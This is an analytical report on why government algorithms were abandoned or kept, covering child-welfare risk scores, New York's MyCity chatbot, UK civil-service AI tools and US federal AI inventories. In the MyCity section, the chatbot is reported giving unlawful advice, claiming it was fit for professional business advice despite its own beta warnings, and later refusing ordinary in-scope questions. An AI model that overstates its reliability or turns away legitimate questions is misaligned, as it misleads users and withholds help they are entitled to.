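George Sheldon became director of the Illinois Department of Children and Family Services in 2015, after a series of child deaths. A program called Rapid Safety Feedback was central to the reforms he promised, as Jackson and Marx (2017) reported in the Chicago Tribune. Eckerd Connects, a Florida non-profit, and its commercial partner, Mindshare Technology, searched the department's electronic files and gave children named in abuse allegations a score from 1 to 100. The department said publicly that the score rated a child's risk of death or severe injury in the next two years.

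Eckerd had developed the tool while running child welfare services in Hillsborough County, Florida, according to The Chronicle of Social Change. An earlier Tribune story, quoted in *DCFS says it’s scrapping predictive analytics program* (Miller, 2017), reported that Sheldon had worked closely with Eckerd in Florida before coming to Illinois. The Tribune story put the contract at $375,000, while later reports give $366,000.

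The program gave 4,100 children a 90 percent probability of death or serious injury and 369 children a 100 percent probability, according to Gizmodo's report on the Tribune's investigation. If the 90 percent scores had been accurate, about 3,700 of those 4,100 would have died or suffered serious injuries within two years. Semaj Crosby and Itachi Boyle, both under two, died after several abuse allegations, and the software had flagged neither.

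Sheldon's successor, Beverly Walker, ended the program in December 2017 because it "didn't seem to be predicting much", according to Associated Press (2017). The news agency also wrote that the department was "suspending" its use, but Walker said she had decided not to proceed with the contract, so this was an abandonment. She gave her reason publicly at the time.

Eckerd Connects defended its model, replying that the 4,100 cases were less than 3 percent of the more than 150,000 it had analysed over two years, and that the department had admitted to multiple errors in the data it supplied. A score showed how closely a child's case resembled past cases of death or severe maltreatment, not the chance that the child would come to harm. Eckerd said it had corrected confusing wording on the department's portal. It also said it had recommended the scores for experienced professionals trained on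 the model, not for front-line caseworkers.

Part of this defence is reasonable, because deaths and severe injuries are so rare that even a good ranking would produce mostly false alarms and miss some children. Suppose that 100 of the 150,000 cases ended in death or severe injury, and 50 of these were among the 4,100 with the highest scores. A child in that group would be about 18 times as likely to come to serious harm as the average child, but almost 99 percent of the group would be false alarms, and the software would have missed 50 children. The two deaths therefore don't prove that the ranking was useless. Judging it would require knowing how many high-scoring children came to serious harm, and neither Walker nor Eckerd gave that number in their public remarks.

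The wording is harder to excuse. A caseworker who reads "100 percent" will expect the child to be harmed, and will stop trusting the tool after a few warnings prove wrong. Eckerd itself regretted language suggesting it could predict the probability of harm, according to the Associated Press's *Illinois child welfare to end use of predictive program*.

After dropping the program, the department set out to change how it indexed and linked its investigations, and considered asking for a law allowing it to keep records of unproven allegations. This fits Eckerd's complaint about the data, because software can't count earlier allegations against a family if the records are missing or unlinked.

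### Oregon's correction and its replacement

Oregon began using its Safety at Screening Tool in 2018. Ho and Burke (2022) reported for the Associated Press that the tool was modelled on the one in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and estimated the risk that a child would later enter foster care or become the subject of an investigation. Hotline workers saw a numerical score and decided for themselves whether to send an investigator. Unlike Allegheny, Oregon calculated the score using only its own child welfare records.

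Those records reflect past decisions, so a model trained on them can repeat any bias they contain, as could one trained on Amsterdam's old fraud files. Oregon DHS, the state's human services department, added a "fairness correction", a statistical adjustment meant to prevent "the automation and continuation of decision inequity".

Amsterdam reweighted its training data. Another correction adjusts the scores until the tool wrongly flags the same share of harmless cases in each group. But if recorded rates differ between groups, equalising one kind of error usually makes something else unequal, such as what a given score means for each group. Developers also have to judge how much of the recorded difference comes from bias and how much from real differences in danger, which they can't determine from the records alone.

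On 19 May 2022, the department's deputy director told staff by email that the hotline would stop using the tool at the end of June, in order to reduce disparities in who was investigated. A few weeks earlier, the Associated Press had reported that Allegheny's tool flagged a disproportionate number of Black children, and Ron Wyden, a US senator for Oregon, had then asked the department about racial bias. The department was already preparing a replacement when the story ran. Evident Change's manual for Oregon's new process, *SDM Screening and Response Priority Assessment Policy and Procedures* (2021), dates from November 2021, about five months before the story. A spokesman said the algorithm would "no longer be necessary" because it didn't work with the new process, but he wouldn't say what disparities had influenced the change. The press coverage can't have started the search for an alternative,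 though it may have affected the timing or how the department explained its decision.

The new process, Structured Decision Making (SDM), began in August 2022, according to Oregon DHS. Staff apply written definitions to decide whether a report needs a response and, if so, how quickly. SDM replaced the older model without introducing a newer one, so Oregon kept a standard procedure but gave up statistical prediction.

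It is uncertain whether this improved decisions. A California study compared a predictive model with another SDM tool for assessing a family's risk. Among the 7 percent of children whom the model rated most at risk, 74.9 percent later entered foster care, compared with 50.3 percent of an equally large group that SDM rated most at risk, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). But two of the researchers had also built Allegheny's tool, and Oregon adopted a different SDM tool from the one they tested. Officials' decisions also affect which children enter foster care, so the result doesn't directly show which method was better at finding children in danger.

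Oregon also paused a pilot of a second algorithm, meant to help decide when foster children could return to their families, because the data were inadequate. It considered three others, including one to predict the risk of death or severe injury, but built none.

### How Allegheny County scores a call

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. State law requires the county to investigate allegations of abuse and of the most serious neglect. For other reports, about 85 percent of those in the research data, the screener decides whether to investigate, and the tool is meant to help with that decision. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes how the tool works.

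For each child in the home, the model estimates the chance that a court will order the child's removal within two years if the county investigates. It uses records about everyone named in the report, including earlier reports to child protection, contact with the courts, the jail and other county services, and the child's birth record. Race isn't an input. The developers built the first version from nearly 77,000 reports from 2010 to 2014, with 800 possible inputs. That version also predicted whether someone would report the family again, but the county dropped this prediction because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

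The software turns the estimate into a score from 1, the lowest risk, to 20. If several children live in the home, the screener sees only the highest score. The county has changed its rules for extreme scores several times, and in 2024 there were three possible displays:

- **High-risk protocol:** the score is 18 to 20 and at least one child is under 16. The default is to investigate.
- **Low-risk protocol:** the score is 1 to 12 and every child is at least seven. The default is not to investigate.
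- **No protocol:** in all other cases, the screener sees the number and there is no default.

Suppose a teacher reports that three siblings, aged 4, 9 and 13, often come to school hungry, and the model gives them scores of 7, 11 and 18. The screener sees only the words "high-risk protocol". The screener needs a supervisor's approval to dismiss the report, but wouldn't need approval to override the low-risk default. If the county does investigate, the investigator never sees the score, so it can't directly influence the decision to remove a child.

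An early study found that supervisors overrode about a quarter of the investigations the county then called "mandatory". In the first year, a fault caused the software to display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined what happened. According to the county's review, the screeners' decisions followed the correct scores, which they hadn't seen, more closely than the wrong ones on their screens. They evidently had enough other information to notice that something was wrong.

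In interviews, however, screeners didn't know which data the tool used or how it weighed them. Some reran it with slightly different details to find out. Others felt pressured to follow it or were reluctant to do the extra work needed to disagree.

### What the evaluations found

The county arranged for an outside evaluation before the tool went live. It asked for proposals in December 2015 and hired a Stanford team in early 2016, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). It also commissioned a consulting firm to study how staff were using the tool, and two academics reviewed the tool's ethics and found it appropriate.

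The Stanford researchers found a "moderate" increase in accuracy, according to Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023). They counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the county then opened a case, connected the family with an existing one, or received another report about the family within 60 days. A decision not to investigate counted as accurate if nobody reported the child again for two months. This is a weak measure, because a second call from a hostile neighbour would make an investigation "accurate" even if the child was safe. The county had stopped predicting repeat reports for much the same reason.

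Rittenhouse and colleagues used a more serious outcome, counting reports that screeners dismissed but that were followed by a court removing a child within six months. After the county adopted the tool, these cases fell from 1.5 to 1.2 percent of all reports about white children and from 3.0 to 2.7 percent of those about Black children. Investigations that confirmed no allegation also fell, by 18 percent for both groups. The team had no comparison group for the missed cases, so some other change in the county could explain part of that improvement. A general trend is unlikely to explain the 18 percent fall, because investigations that confirmed no allegation rose over the same period among reports that the county must always investigate by law.

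Two of the study's three authors, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, built the tool for the county and disclose interests in a data analytics company. A journal reviewed the paper, but research by people with no stake in the tool would be more convincing.

The cleanest evidence comes from a randomised trial in Larimer County, Colorado, that gave workers access to a similar score for some reports but not others. Rittenhouse and colleagues recount that access to the score reduced the number of children who went to hospital with injuries. *Better Together?* (2025) estimates that the algorithm lowered the share of Black children under investigation by 13 percentage points. That estimate is imprecise, which is unsurprising given that only 4 percent of the children in contact with Larimer's child protection system were Black.

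### The dispute over race

The Associated Press story of April 2022 relied on research at Carnegie Mellon University. The county then sent the researchers corrected data, and they repeated their analysis. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, found that the tool had marked 32.5 percent of Black children and 20.8 percent of white children for a mandatory investigation. They also simulated a county with no screeners, in which the tool's "high risk" label alone decided whom to investigate:

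| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Screeners using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

County officials called the research "hypothetical" because workers can always override the tool and nobody intended it to work alone. That is a fair objection to the last row of the table. The gap in that row also depends on the researchers' cut-off, which would have led to investigations of 58 percent of all children, considerably more than the screeners investigated. With the stricter cut-off for mandatory investigations, the gap would be 11.7 points. But the objection doesn't apply to the mandatory flags, which the tool did produce and which set the default.

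The county also argues that the tool reduces racial disparities, and Rittenhouse and colleagues support this. In their data from 2010 to 2019, screeners had been 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about Black children than one about white children, and the tool cut this gap by 3.3 points. Among reports with scores from 18 to 20, it cut the gap by 6.0 points, or 65 percent. The county's 2024 review, citing a draft of the same study, had reported an 83 percent reduction for this group. The racial gap in removals within three months also shrank by an estimated 1.7 points, although the statistical evidence for this is weaker.

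Both results can be true. The tool gives high scores to Black children more often, which produces the unequal flags. But before 2016, screeners were more likely to investigate Black families than white families with the same score. The high-risk default applies to both groups, so it led screeners to investigate high-scoring white families they would not have investigated before. The gap in investigation rates at a given score shrank, even though the scores remained unequal.

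It is less clear how much the overall gap shrank. The first two rows of the Carnegie Mellon table show a drop of only 0.7 points, but they count children instead of reports and start in 2015. In Rittenhouse and colleagues' own year-by-year analysis, the gap fell sharply when the county introduced the tool and then widened again, except among the reports with the highest scores. Neither team's data gives much support to the claim that the tool made disparities worse. The county's claim that the tool reduced them has fairly good support for high-risk reports but weak support for reports as a whole.

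Neither team can say how much of the difference in scores reflects danger to children. Critics point out that the county's data come mostly from poor people. A family that pays privately for addiction treatment may not appear in records that a poorer family can't avoid. In the Carnegie Mellon researchers' first analysis, the tool alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the screeners who used it. With the corrected data it was 2 points less accurate, so Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they couldn't say which was better.

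### Still in use in 2026

The Human Rights Data Analysis Group and the ACLU examined the tool and were concerned that it was "forever flagging" parents with disabilities (HRDAG, 2023). The ACLU also argued in *The Devil is in the Details* that technical choices in the tool's design can amount to policy decisions. Burke (2023) reported in January that the US Justice Department was looking into possible discrimination against families with disabilities. A lawyer filed a civil rights complaint for one such family and filed or assisted with similar claims for two others, according to ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*. No outcome is publicly known.

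Allegheny County very likely still uses its screening tool. In late October 2026, the Department of Human Services' web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* still described it in the present tense. The page is undated and could be out of date, but Rittenhouse and colleagues, in a July 2026 paper, also write as if screeners still use the tool. Johnson and colleagues divide campaigns against algorithms into six phases, from discovery to death, and the campaign against this tool has got as far as a public argument with its owner.

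The website says the score estimates a child's likelihood of "experiencing harm within two years", but the model predicts whether a court will remove the child from home. A court can remove a child by mistake, and many children suffer harm without anyone removing them. The error is less alarming than the "100 percent" scores in Illinois, but it is of the same kind.

### Plans that stopped before full use

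Redden and colleagues list three other child welfare projects that governments decided not to pursue. The Danish one, named after the municipality of Gladsaxe, lasted from 2017 to 2018. Hackney Council in London worked on its Early Help Profiling System from 2015 to 2019. From 2012 to 2015, New Zealand's government considered using predictive modelling to identify children at risk of abuse and neglect. Around the time it dropped the plan, a team led from Auckland University of Technology was working on the Allegheny tool, so a lack of local expertise probably wasn't why.

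California also abandoned a proposal for a statewide model in 2019, after considering how it might affect racial equity. Proposals abandoned before deployment may be more common than cancelled tools that staff had used for years. By the ACLU's count, fewer than half of the states that had considered a tool had deployed one by 2022, though some of the others may still have been deciding.

### Why one tool survived

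| | Illinois | Oregon | Allegheny County |
|---|---|---|---|
| In use | 2015–2017 | 2018–2022 | 2016 to at least 2026 |
| Built by | Outside firms | The state agency | A university team for the county |
| Outcome predicted | Death or severe injury | Foster care or investigation | Removal by a court |
| Published evidence | No outcome study known | Design report, no outcome study known | Several outcome studies |
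| Who decides | Staff | Staff | Staff, with defaults for extreme scores |
| Leadership | New director ended the tool | About to hire its eighth child welfare director in six years | A long-serving supporter |

Oregon developed its own tool, adapted it to local concerns, and dropped it after four years, so public control does not guarantee that a tool will last. It might still make abandonment less likely, because an agency that runs its own model can correct and explain it, while one that contracts for a service can let the contract lapse. Allegheny, which also has its own model, has revised it several times.

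Staff discretion doesn't set Allegheny apart either, since workers in all three places could disagree with the score, and Allegheny was the only one of the three known to set defaults. Discretion may still have helped the county politically, because it could answer any criticism of the scores by pointing to the people who made the decisions. Discretion can also reduce a tool's effect on decisions. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they ignored scores in the middle of the range and seldom changed a decision to match the score. An agency loses little by dropping a tool that rarely changes decisions, but it also has little reason to fight over it.

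Whether a tool had published evaluations fits the three cases better. When reporters and senators asked questions, Allegheny could produce studies, while Wyden could call Oregon's algorithms "untested". Allegheny's evaluations weren't only a result of the tool's survival, because the county hired its evaluators before launch, though tools that survive do have more time to collect studies. An evaluation can also lead a government to drop a tool, as Amsterdam's pilot of Smart Check did, so having results it could defend probably helped Allegheny.

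The history of leadership at these agencies is also consistent with the tools' fates. In Illinois, one director championed the program and the next cancelled it. Erin Dalton, who helped introduce Allegheny's tool, was the department's deputy director when she defended it in MuckRock's *Faced with spikes in child abuse reports, one Pennsylvania county turns to*, and by 2022 she was its director. However, directors often lose their jobs after children die, and agencies in such a crisis are also likely to buy a tool in a hurry. The crisis could explain both the change of director and the failure of the tool.

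The outcome a tool predicts may matter as much as any of these factors. Illinois promised to predict deaths, so every death the software missed was a public failure. Allegheny predicts removals from the home, which followed about 5 percent of reports within three months in Rittenhouse and colleagues' data. Removals are frequent enough for researchers to measure whether the tool works, and a single missed case won't discredit it.

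Three tools are too few to show which of at least five explanations mattered most. Oregon dropped a tool it had built in-house, so building in-house isn't enough to keep a tool. Staff discretion isn't enough either, since both cancelled tools allowed it. Allegheny had evaluation, stable leadership and a measurable outcome together, so this comparison can't separate their effects. The other states that had deployed tools by 2022 could provide a better test if someone recorded who built each tool, what it predicted, who evaluated it, how often the agency changed directors, and whether staff still use it.

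## Chatbots and other generative AI tools in New York and London

The child-welfare tools were trained on thousands of local case files, and each could do only one job. Since 2023, governments have also been trying tools built on *large language models*, programs that are trained on enormous amounts of text and write an answer piece by piece by predicting what comes next. The same model can answer a shopkeeper's question, summarise a medical file or draft a letter, so a small team can get a useful tool running in weeks. Software companies can build on the same kind of model, and may soon offer a better tool than the government's own.

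Some of these tools, such as a chatbot for business owners, are not automated decision systems in the strict sense, because they inform the users' decisions rather than the city's. A program that summarises evidence for an official deciding a disability claim does qualify. Official registers can include both kinds of tool, so both can affect counts of the systems governments stop using.

### New York's adviser for small businesses

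New York City launched the MyCity chatbot in September 2023, and Mayor Eric Adams presented it at an event the next month. Business owners could ask questions and get answers drawn from more than 2,000 of the city's web pages. The bot ran on Microsoft's AI service, and Futurism's *Fight City Hall* puts the cost of building it at more than $600,000. It was a small part of MyCity, a plan to bring city services together on one website. The city had spent more than $100 million on the plan by October 2025.

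On 29 March 2024, The Markup and a local newsroom, THE CITY, reported that the bot was giving businesses unlawful advice. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), published four days later, repeats some of the answers. The bot said that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, shops could refuse cash, and landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers. The first two practices are illegal, and the third is legal only in rare circumstances.

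These errors were much easier to find than those in the older systems. Journalists had to obtain Rotterdam's welfare model before they could test it, but anyone with a browser could test the MyCity bot, and readers did. A tenants' lawyer asked whether New Yorkers could withhold rent if their landlord didn't make repairs, and got a flat no. When the journalists entered the same question twice, both answers differed sharply from the one the lawyer got. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so a correct answer in a test doesn't guarantee a correct answer for the next person who asks.

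Adams promised to fix the problems and have "the best chatbot system on the globe". His chief adviser compared the bot to MapQuest, an online map service that also had errors at first. A wrong answer about wages or tips can get a business into legal trouble straight away, though some patience with a new technology is reasonable. The city's commissioner for small businesses had told a panel that March that government could not risk losing people's trust "even one time".

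The city kept the bot online and added warnings to its page that it was a beta product, still being tested, and that users should not treat its answers as legal or professional advice. When The Markup then asked the bot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it said yes.

### From wrong answers to missing ones

The city later improved some of the bot's answers and apparently narrowed the range of questions it would answer, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). In March 2025 the city extended the bot from business matters to city services in general.

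The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the city's chatbot often failed to answer questions at all. When the auditors asked about business waste, it replied that it only knew about New York City government topics, but it gave a detailed answer when they repeated the question. Small changes in wording, even writing "nyc" instead of "NYC", also affected its responses. The auditors worried that this would put people with learning disabilities or limited English at a disadvantage. In one of the city's own reviews, the bot failed to answer 23 of the 48 questions it should have answered, including one about who the mayor was.

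The audit's examples from 2025 are mostly refusals and inconsistent replies rather than unlawful advice. Tighter limits may have made the bot both less dangerous and less useful. A chatbot that declines any question that looks unfamiliar will give fewer false answers, but it will also turn away more people with ordinary questions.

The city claimed that more than 95 percent of the chatbot's answers were accurate. The auditors objected that the city had divided by the number of recorded prompts instead of all the questions people had asked. With all questions included, the rate for August 2025 was between 84.8 and 92.7 percent. This range still depends on the city's own judgement of which answers were accurate.

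User ratings were even more open to interpretation. In July and August 2025, people asked the bot more than 2,200 questions but rated only 70 of the answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors reported this as 71 percent dissatisfied. The city put negative feedback at about 2.25 percent of all responses, which is roughly 50 divided by 2,200. That calculation counts everyone who gave no rating as satisfied. Neither figure is a good estimate of dissatisfaction, because annoyed users are probably more likely to leave a rating, while many others would have just closed the page.

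The same figures show that the bot got little use. If about 1,100 questions a month was typical, it received around 31,000 in its 28 months, and construction alone cost about $20 a question.

### A new mayor and a budget gap

Zohran Mamdani succeeded Adams in January 2026 and faced a budget gap of $12 billion. At a press conference late that month, reporters asked what he might cut, and he named the chatbot. He called it "functionally unusable" and said it was costing around half a million dollars. A member of his transition team had seen the reporting by The Markup and THE CITY and suggested cutting the bot to save money. By 4 February the city had taken it down.

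The notice on the bot's page stated only that the beta test had ended, and directed visitors to the city's main website. Mamdani had already given his reasons in public, so this was not a quiet abandonment. It was also not really the end of a pilot, because the bot had been open to the whole public for more than two years and officials had told the auditors that they had no plans to take it out of beta testing.

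Saving money explains little of the decision to close the bot. Mamdani's figure of half a million dollars is about 0.004 percent of the $12 billion budget gap, and he said it would not close the gap. The Markup could not determine the bot's maintenance cost, but noted that his figure was close to the reported cost of building it. If he meant the construction cost, the city had already spent most of that money and would save much less by closing the bot.

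The bot's poor record gave the city good reason to close it, but the city had known about that record for 22 months and acted only after Mamdani replaced Adams as mayor. Adams had staked some of his reputation on the bot, and Mamdani could present it as an example of his predecessor's waste. Illinois had also dropped its child-welfare scores after a change of director.

### The welfare department's prototypes

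In November 2024 DWP, the British welfare department, presented two AI prototypes as examples of how the technology could help its staff. By late January 2025 it had dropped at least half a dozen prototypes, including those two, according to The Independent.

One of the two, Aigent, was meant to speed up decisions on the personal independence payment, a benefit for people with a disability or long-term illness. It summarised the evidence in a claim for use in the decision letter. The other, A-cubed, would have given quick summaries of rules and policy to work coaches, the jobcentre staff who advise jobseekers, according to *DWP AI*, a blog post from early 2025. The rest included tools for training staff and communicating with the public.

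The Guardian, which learned of the decisions through information requests, reported that officials had found it hard to make AI systems scalable, reliable and thoroughly tested. A prototype that works for 20 staff may be too expensive or too slow for thousands, even if every summary is right. An unreliable prototype shouldn't be expanded, however cheap it is, because a summary that omits one sentence from a doctor's letter could cost a disabled person money. Without results for each prototype, we can't tell which of these problems ended it.

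DWP publicised Aigent and A-cubed when they looked promising but didn't announce that it had dropped them. Dropping them may still have been sensible. A department that tries many cheap prototypes should expect to abandon most of them, and it is better to find out that a tool is unreliable before it contributes to thousands of benefit decisions.

DWP kept its "whitemail" tool, which scans letters from claimants for signs that the writer is vulnerable. Western (2025), in *Department for Work and Pensions*, told Parliament that the tool flagged letters for staff, who decided what to do, and that it complemented existing systems. That probably made it easier to keep, since the older systems may still catch a letter the software misses, whereas a mistake in Aigent's summary could have gone straight into a decision letter. The minister's answer doesn't establish how many vulnerable people the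 tool finds or misses.

DWP also kept experimenting. The National Audit Office's *DWP's approach to innovation*, published in October 2026, describes AI that helps keep child maintenance payments going and helps produce staff training materials. It reports "indications of positive impact" but says the department should do more to share what it learned. Staff training was one purpose of the prototypes dropped by early 2025, so DWP evidently hadn't given up on using AI for it.

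### How Redbox ended

Redbox was a chat assistant for civil servants. According to *Redbox*, the entry by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in the British register, users could choose from several language models, add their own documents and give the model a task of their choice. The government's Incubator for AI built it without an outside supplier, first in the Cabinet Office and later in DSIT. More than 6,000 people used it, in about 150,000 conversations.

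The Incubator retired Redbox's code in December 2025. Neowin's *UK government says AI has been successful so far* reports that similar tools had come with Microsoft packages the government had already bought. Commercial products therefore replaced Redbox, and nothing in the official explanation suggests that it had worked badly. Redbox's developers moved to other projects, including GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot for the public.

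Redbox gave officials access to existing language models rather than its own. The commercial products replaced everything around the model: the secure login, document upload and chat window. These had been worth building in 2024, when many officials had no approved way to use a language model at work. Once their ordinary office software included one, a government team was maintaining a duplicate of what departments already had.

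One copy of Redbox survived, at the Department for Business and Trade. The department had got it running in a month in 2024 and had since changed it so much that the name had become misleading (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026, *From Redbox to DBT Assist*). Now called DBT Assist, it offers tools for particular jobs, such as checking the argument and evidence in a document before it goes to a minister, or looking up companies in internal databases. It is also designed for sensitive documents, and its answers cite the exact page of a source.

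General products may not replace all of DBT Assist, at least for a while. Anyone can buy an assistant that summarises documents, but not one that is already tailored to what a British minister's office expects and can search the department's own files. Dennen and Chernbumroong, who work on the tool, quote a policy adviser who found the document checker "impressive", but don't report how much time it saves.

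The minister Ian Murray listed Redbox among four closed pilots in a letter to a parliamentary committee, according to Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026). The others were Parlex, which searched parliamentary debates; Caddy, a chatbot for advisers at the charity Citizens Advice; and Medguard, a support tool for pharmacists. Parlex had reached the Cabinet Office and the prime minister's office only in November 2025 and had more than 700 active users.

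Murray wrote that the pilots had shown how AI could make work more efficient, and that "several" were "now superseded by more modern, widely available platforms". The second claim is easy to believe of Redbox but less obvious for Medguard, because a pharmacist needs more from a tool than good summaries. Murray also wanted to move expert staff to work on social housing and education. A department might reasonably close a useful tool to free up its staff, but the tool's users would lose out unless they got a substitute.

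### Consult, a tool that grew

The government kept developing Consult, a tool for public consultations. When a ministry asks the public about a proposed law, thousands of people may answer in their own words, and officials have to read the answers and group them by theme. Consult does the grouping, so analysts can concentrate on what the themes mean.

Central government receives about 23 million consultation answers a year. Analysing them by hand would take around 75,000 working days and cost £20 million. In tests on 26 live consultations, Consult saved more than half a million pounds, about £20,000 per consultation. Its developers compared it with human analysts and report that it consistently matched them.

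These results are better than anything New York published about its chatbot, but they come from the team that built the tool. The often-quoted saving of up to £20 million a year equals the whole estimated cost of analysing the answers by hand. The actual saving would be smaller because departments would still need some staff to check the themes.

Consult's errors are also easier to catch than MyCity's, and they matter less. Analysts can check its themes against a sample of the original answers before anyone acts on them, and one misfiled answer rarely changes the overall results. A business owner who asked the MyCity bot about tips got only one answer and often couldn't tell that it was wrong.

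### Failed, never scaled, or overtaken

The MyCity chatbot failed at its task and ended much as the older scoring systems had, after outsiders exposed its faults and, much later, a new leader acted on them. DWP's prototypes never got past trials. Redbox ended because a better, or at least more convenient, product had overtaken it.

Bristol's benefit scores and Oregon's child-welfare tool were also replaced, but by different, simpler methods. Redbox's users moved to another assistant of the same kind, so the government kept using this type of technology.

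One way to tell whether a product really overtook a tool is to ask whether the tool's users still have something that does the same job. Most Redbox users do, but users of the MyCity bot don't, because the city sent them back to its website. Business owners can ask a commercial chatbot instead, but the city doesn't supply or check one for them. Users of Aigent and A-cubed probably don't have a replacement either. DWP was trying out Microsoft's Copilot with 3,549 staff when it dropped those two tools, but that trial concentrated on central office staff rather than the people who decide claims or advise jobseekers (Markson, 2026, *Copilot trial*).

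This check is useful because officials can call a disappointing tool "superseded" and close it without admitting that it disappointed anyone. The minister's letter doesn't show whether users of Caddy and Medguard got an equivalent.

### Why better products may end more tools

Commercial assistants are likely to overtake more government tools as language models improve. A company can spread the cost of a new feature over millions of customers, while a government team has to pay for it alone. Features that once justified a separate tool, such as reading long documents or citing sources, then become part of ordinary office software.

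Suppose a department spends £600,000 a year maintaining its own assistant for 6,000 staff, or £100 each. If its office software includes an equally good assistant at no extra charge, keeping the old one wastes £600,000 a year. If the new assistant needs a licence at £200 a person, the department has to decide whether the improvement is worth another £100 each. Better models make switching more attractive in both cases, even if the old tool works as well as before.

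Scoring systems such as HART were less likely to be replaced by a general product, because no such product could do their work without the local records. Government tools that depend on special data or unusual rules should last longer for the same reason, as DBT Assist has so far.

When one assistant replaces another, a register lists the first as retired, but officials may be just as productive as before, or more so. The money spent on the first tool isn't necessarily wasted. Officials could use Redbox for more than a year before the alternatives were widely available, and the business department built DBT Assist on Redbox's code. Parlex's developers published the software that lets other language models search parliamentary records, so officials with a commercial assistant could still get part of what Parlex offered.

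Some users lose the benefits if they get no licence for the new product, or if it can't handle their documents. The government also becomes more dependent on its suppliers. Once departments have dismissed or reassigned the people who could build an alternative, a company can raise its price. It can also withdraw the product, as TransUnion did with the benefit checks it sold to British councils.

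## How often public algorithms are abandoned: what registers and inventories show

Estimating how common abandonment is requires a register that covers ordinary systems, not just well-known cases such as SyRI, Robodebt and the MyCity chatbot. The US federal inventory is the most useful register so far, and it suggests that agencies stop about 15 percent of their listed AI projects in a year. Many of those projects were never deployed, so the rate for deployed systems is probably lower, perhaps 10 percent.

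### Sixty-one cases and no total

Redden and colleagues sorted their 61 paused and cancelled systems by the stage each had reached. Governments stopped 31 after deployment, nine after a pilot and three during development. The other 18 were pre-emptive bans. Excluding the bans, governments stopped 72 percent of the systems (31 of 43) after deployment.

A complete list would probably contain many more than three projects abandoned during development or purchasing, and most abandoned systems may never reach use. Of the AI projects that US agencies were still pursuing in 2025 at a known stage, half were in development or purchasing, and projects at that stage probably fail at least as often as working systems. Redden and colleagues looked for what was easy to find in public between February and September 2020. Investigative or critical press coverage, which projects abandoned during purchasing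 rarely attract, existed for 17 of the 31 systems that ended after use.

The sample is also skewed toward North America, which accounts for more than half of the cases (33), and toward policing and law, which account for 32.

### The federal count

US agencies listed about 3,600 AI uses for 2025, and roughly 9 percent of these were retired, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* gives exact counts from OMB's file. The number of uses with no stage is the total minus all the others.

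| Stage in the 2025 inventory | Uses |
|---|---|
| Pre-deployment | 1,479 |
| Pilot | 440 |
| Deployed | 1,040 |
| Retired | 314 |
| No stage given | 338 |
| Total | 3,611 |

A second source supports the figure of 314. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) puts the number of deployed or piloted uses at 1,818, which equals 3,611 minus 1,479 minus 314. That total seems to include the 338 uses with no stage.

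The 9 percent figure is not an annual abandonment rate, because the total includes uses that were new in 2025, which can't be labeled "retired" and so lower the percentage. NASA's list grew from 18 entries to 425, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency was reporting research projects it had previously left out and that there was no major change in how much AI it used. The 407 added entries lowered the retired share of the whole government's list without any agency keeping its systems longer.

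The retirement rate should be calculated from the previous year's total. OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* has 2,133 entries, so 314 retired uses is a rate of 14.7 percent. FedScoop's rounded 9 percent would mean about 325 retired uses and a rate of 15.2 percent. Either way, agencies stopped about 15 percent of their listed uses in a year.

### Two totals for 2024

Some reports give a different total for 2024. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* and Global Government Forum both use 1,757, which would mean the total roughly doubled to 3,611 in 2025. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports growth of 69 percent, which is consistent with a 2024 total of 2,133.

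The smaller total comes from an early version of the same list. The version the White House released in December 2024 covered 37 agencies, according to FedScoop's *Federal government discloses more than 1,700 AI use cases* (2024). Martorana (2025), the federal chief information officer, still put the number at 37 on 15 January in *AI in Action*. By 23 January, OMB's list covered 41 agencies and 2,133 uses.

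The Justice Department's 240 uses were probably the largest late addition, and would account for nearly two thirds of the 376 extra entries. Agencies had to mark uses that could seriously affect people's rights or safety, and Justice marked 124. The total number marked across all agencies rose by exactly that amount between the two versions, from 227 to 351.

Dividing the 314 retired uses by 1,757 would give a rate of 18 percent. That is too high, because the 314 could include some from agencies missing from the early version.

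### Five years at the same rate

If agencies stopped 15 percent of their remaining projects every year, 44 percent (0.85⁵) would be left after five years. Half would be gone in a little over four years.

The rate is unlikely to stay the same for any one group of projects, because agencies tend to stop the weak ones first. Suppose an agency has 50 shaky projects, of which it stops 28 percent a year, and 50 solid ones, of which it stops 2 percent. It stops 15 of the 100 in the first year. Solid projects then make up a growing share of those left, so the rate falls to about 8 percent by the fifth year. At the end of that year 55 projects remain, whereas a constant 15 percent rate would have left 44. A system that has already lasted five years is therefore less likely to be stopped in the next year than the 15 percent rate suggests, and a project proposed last month is more likely to be.

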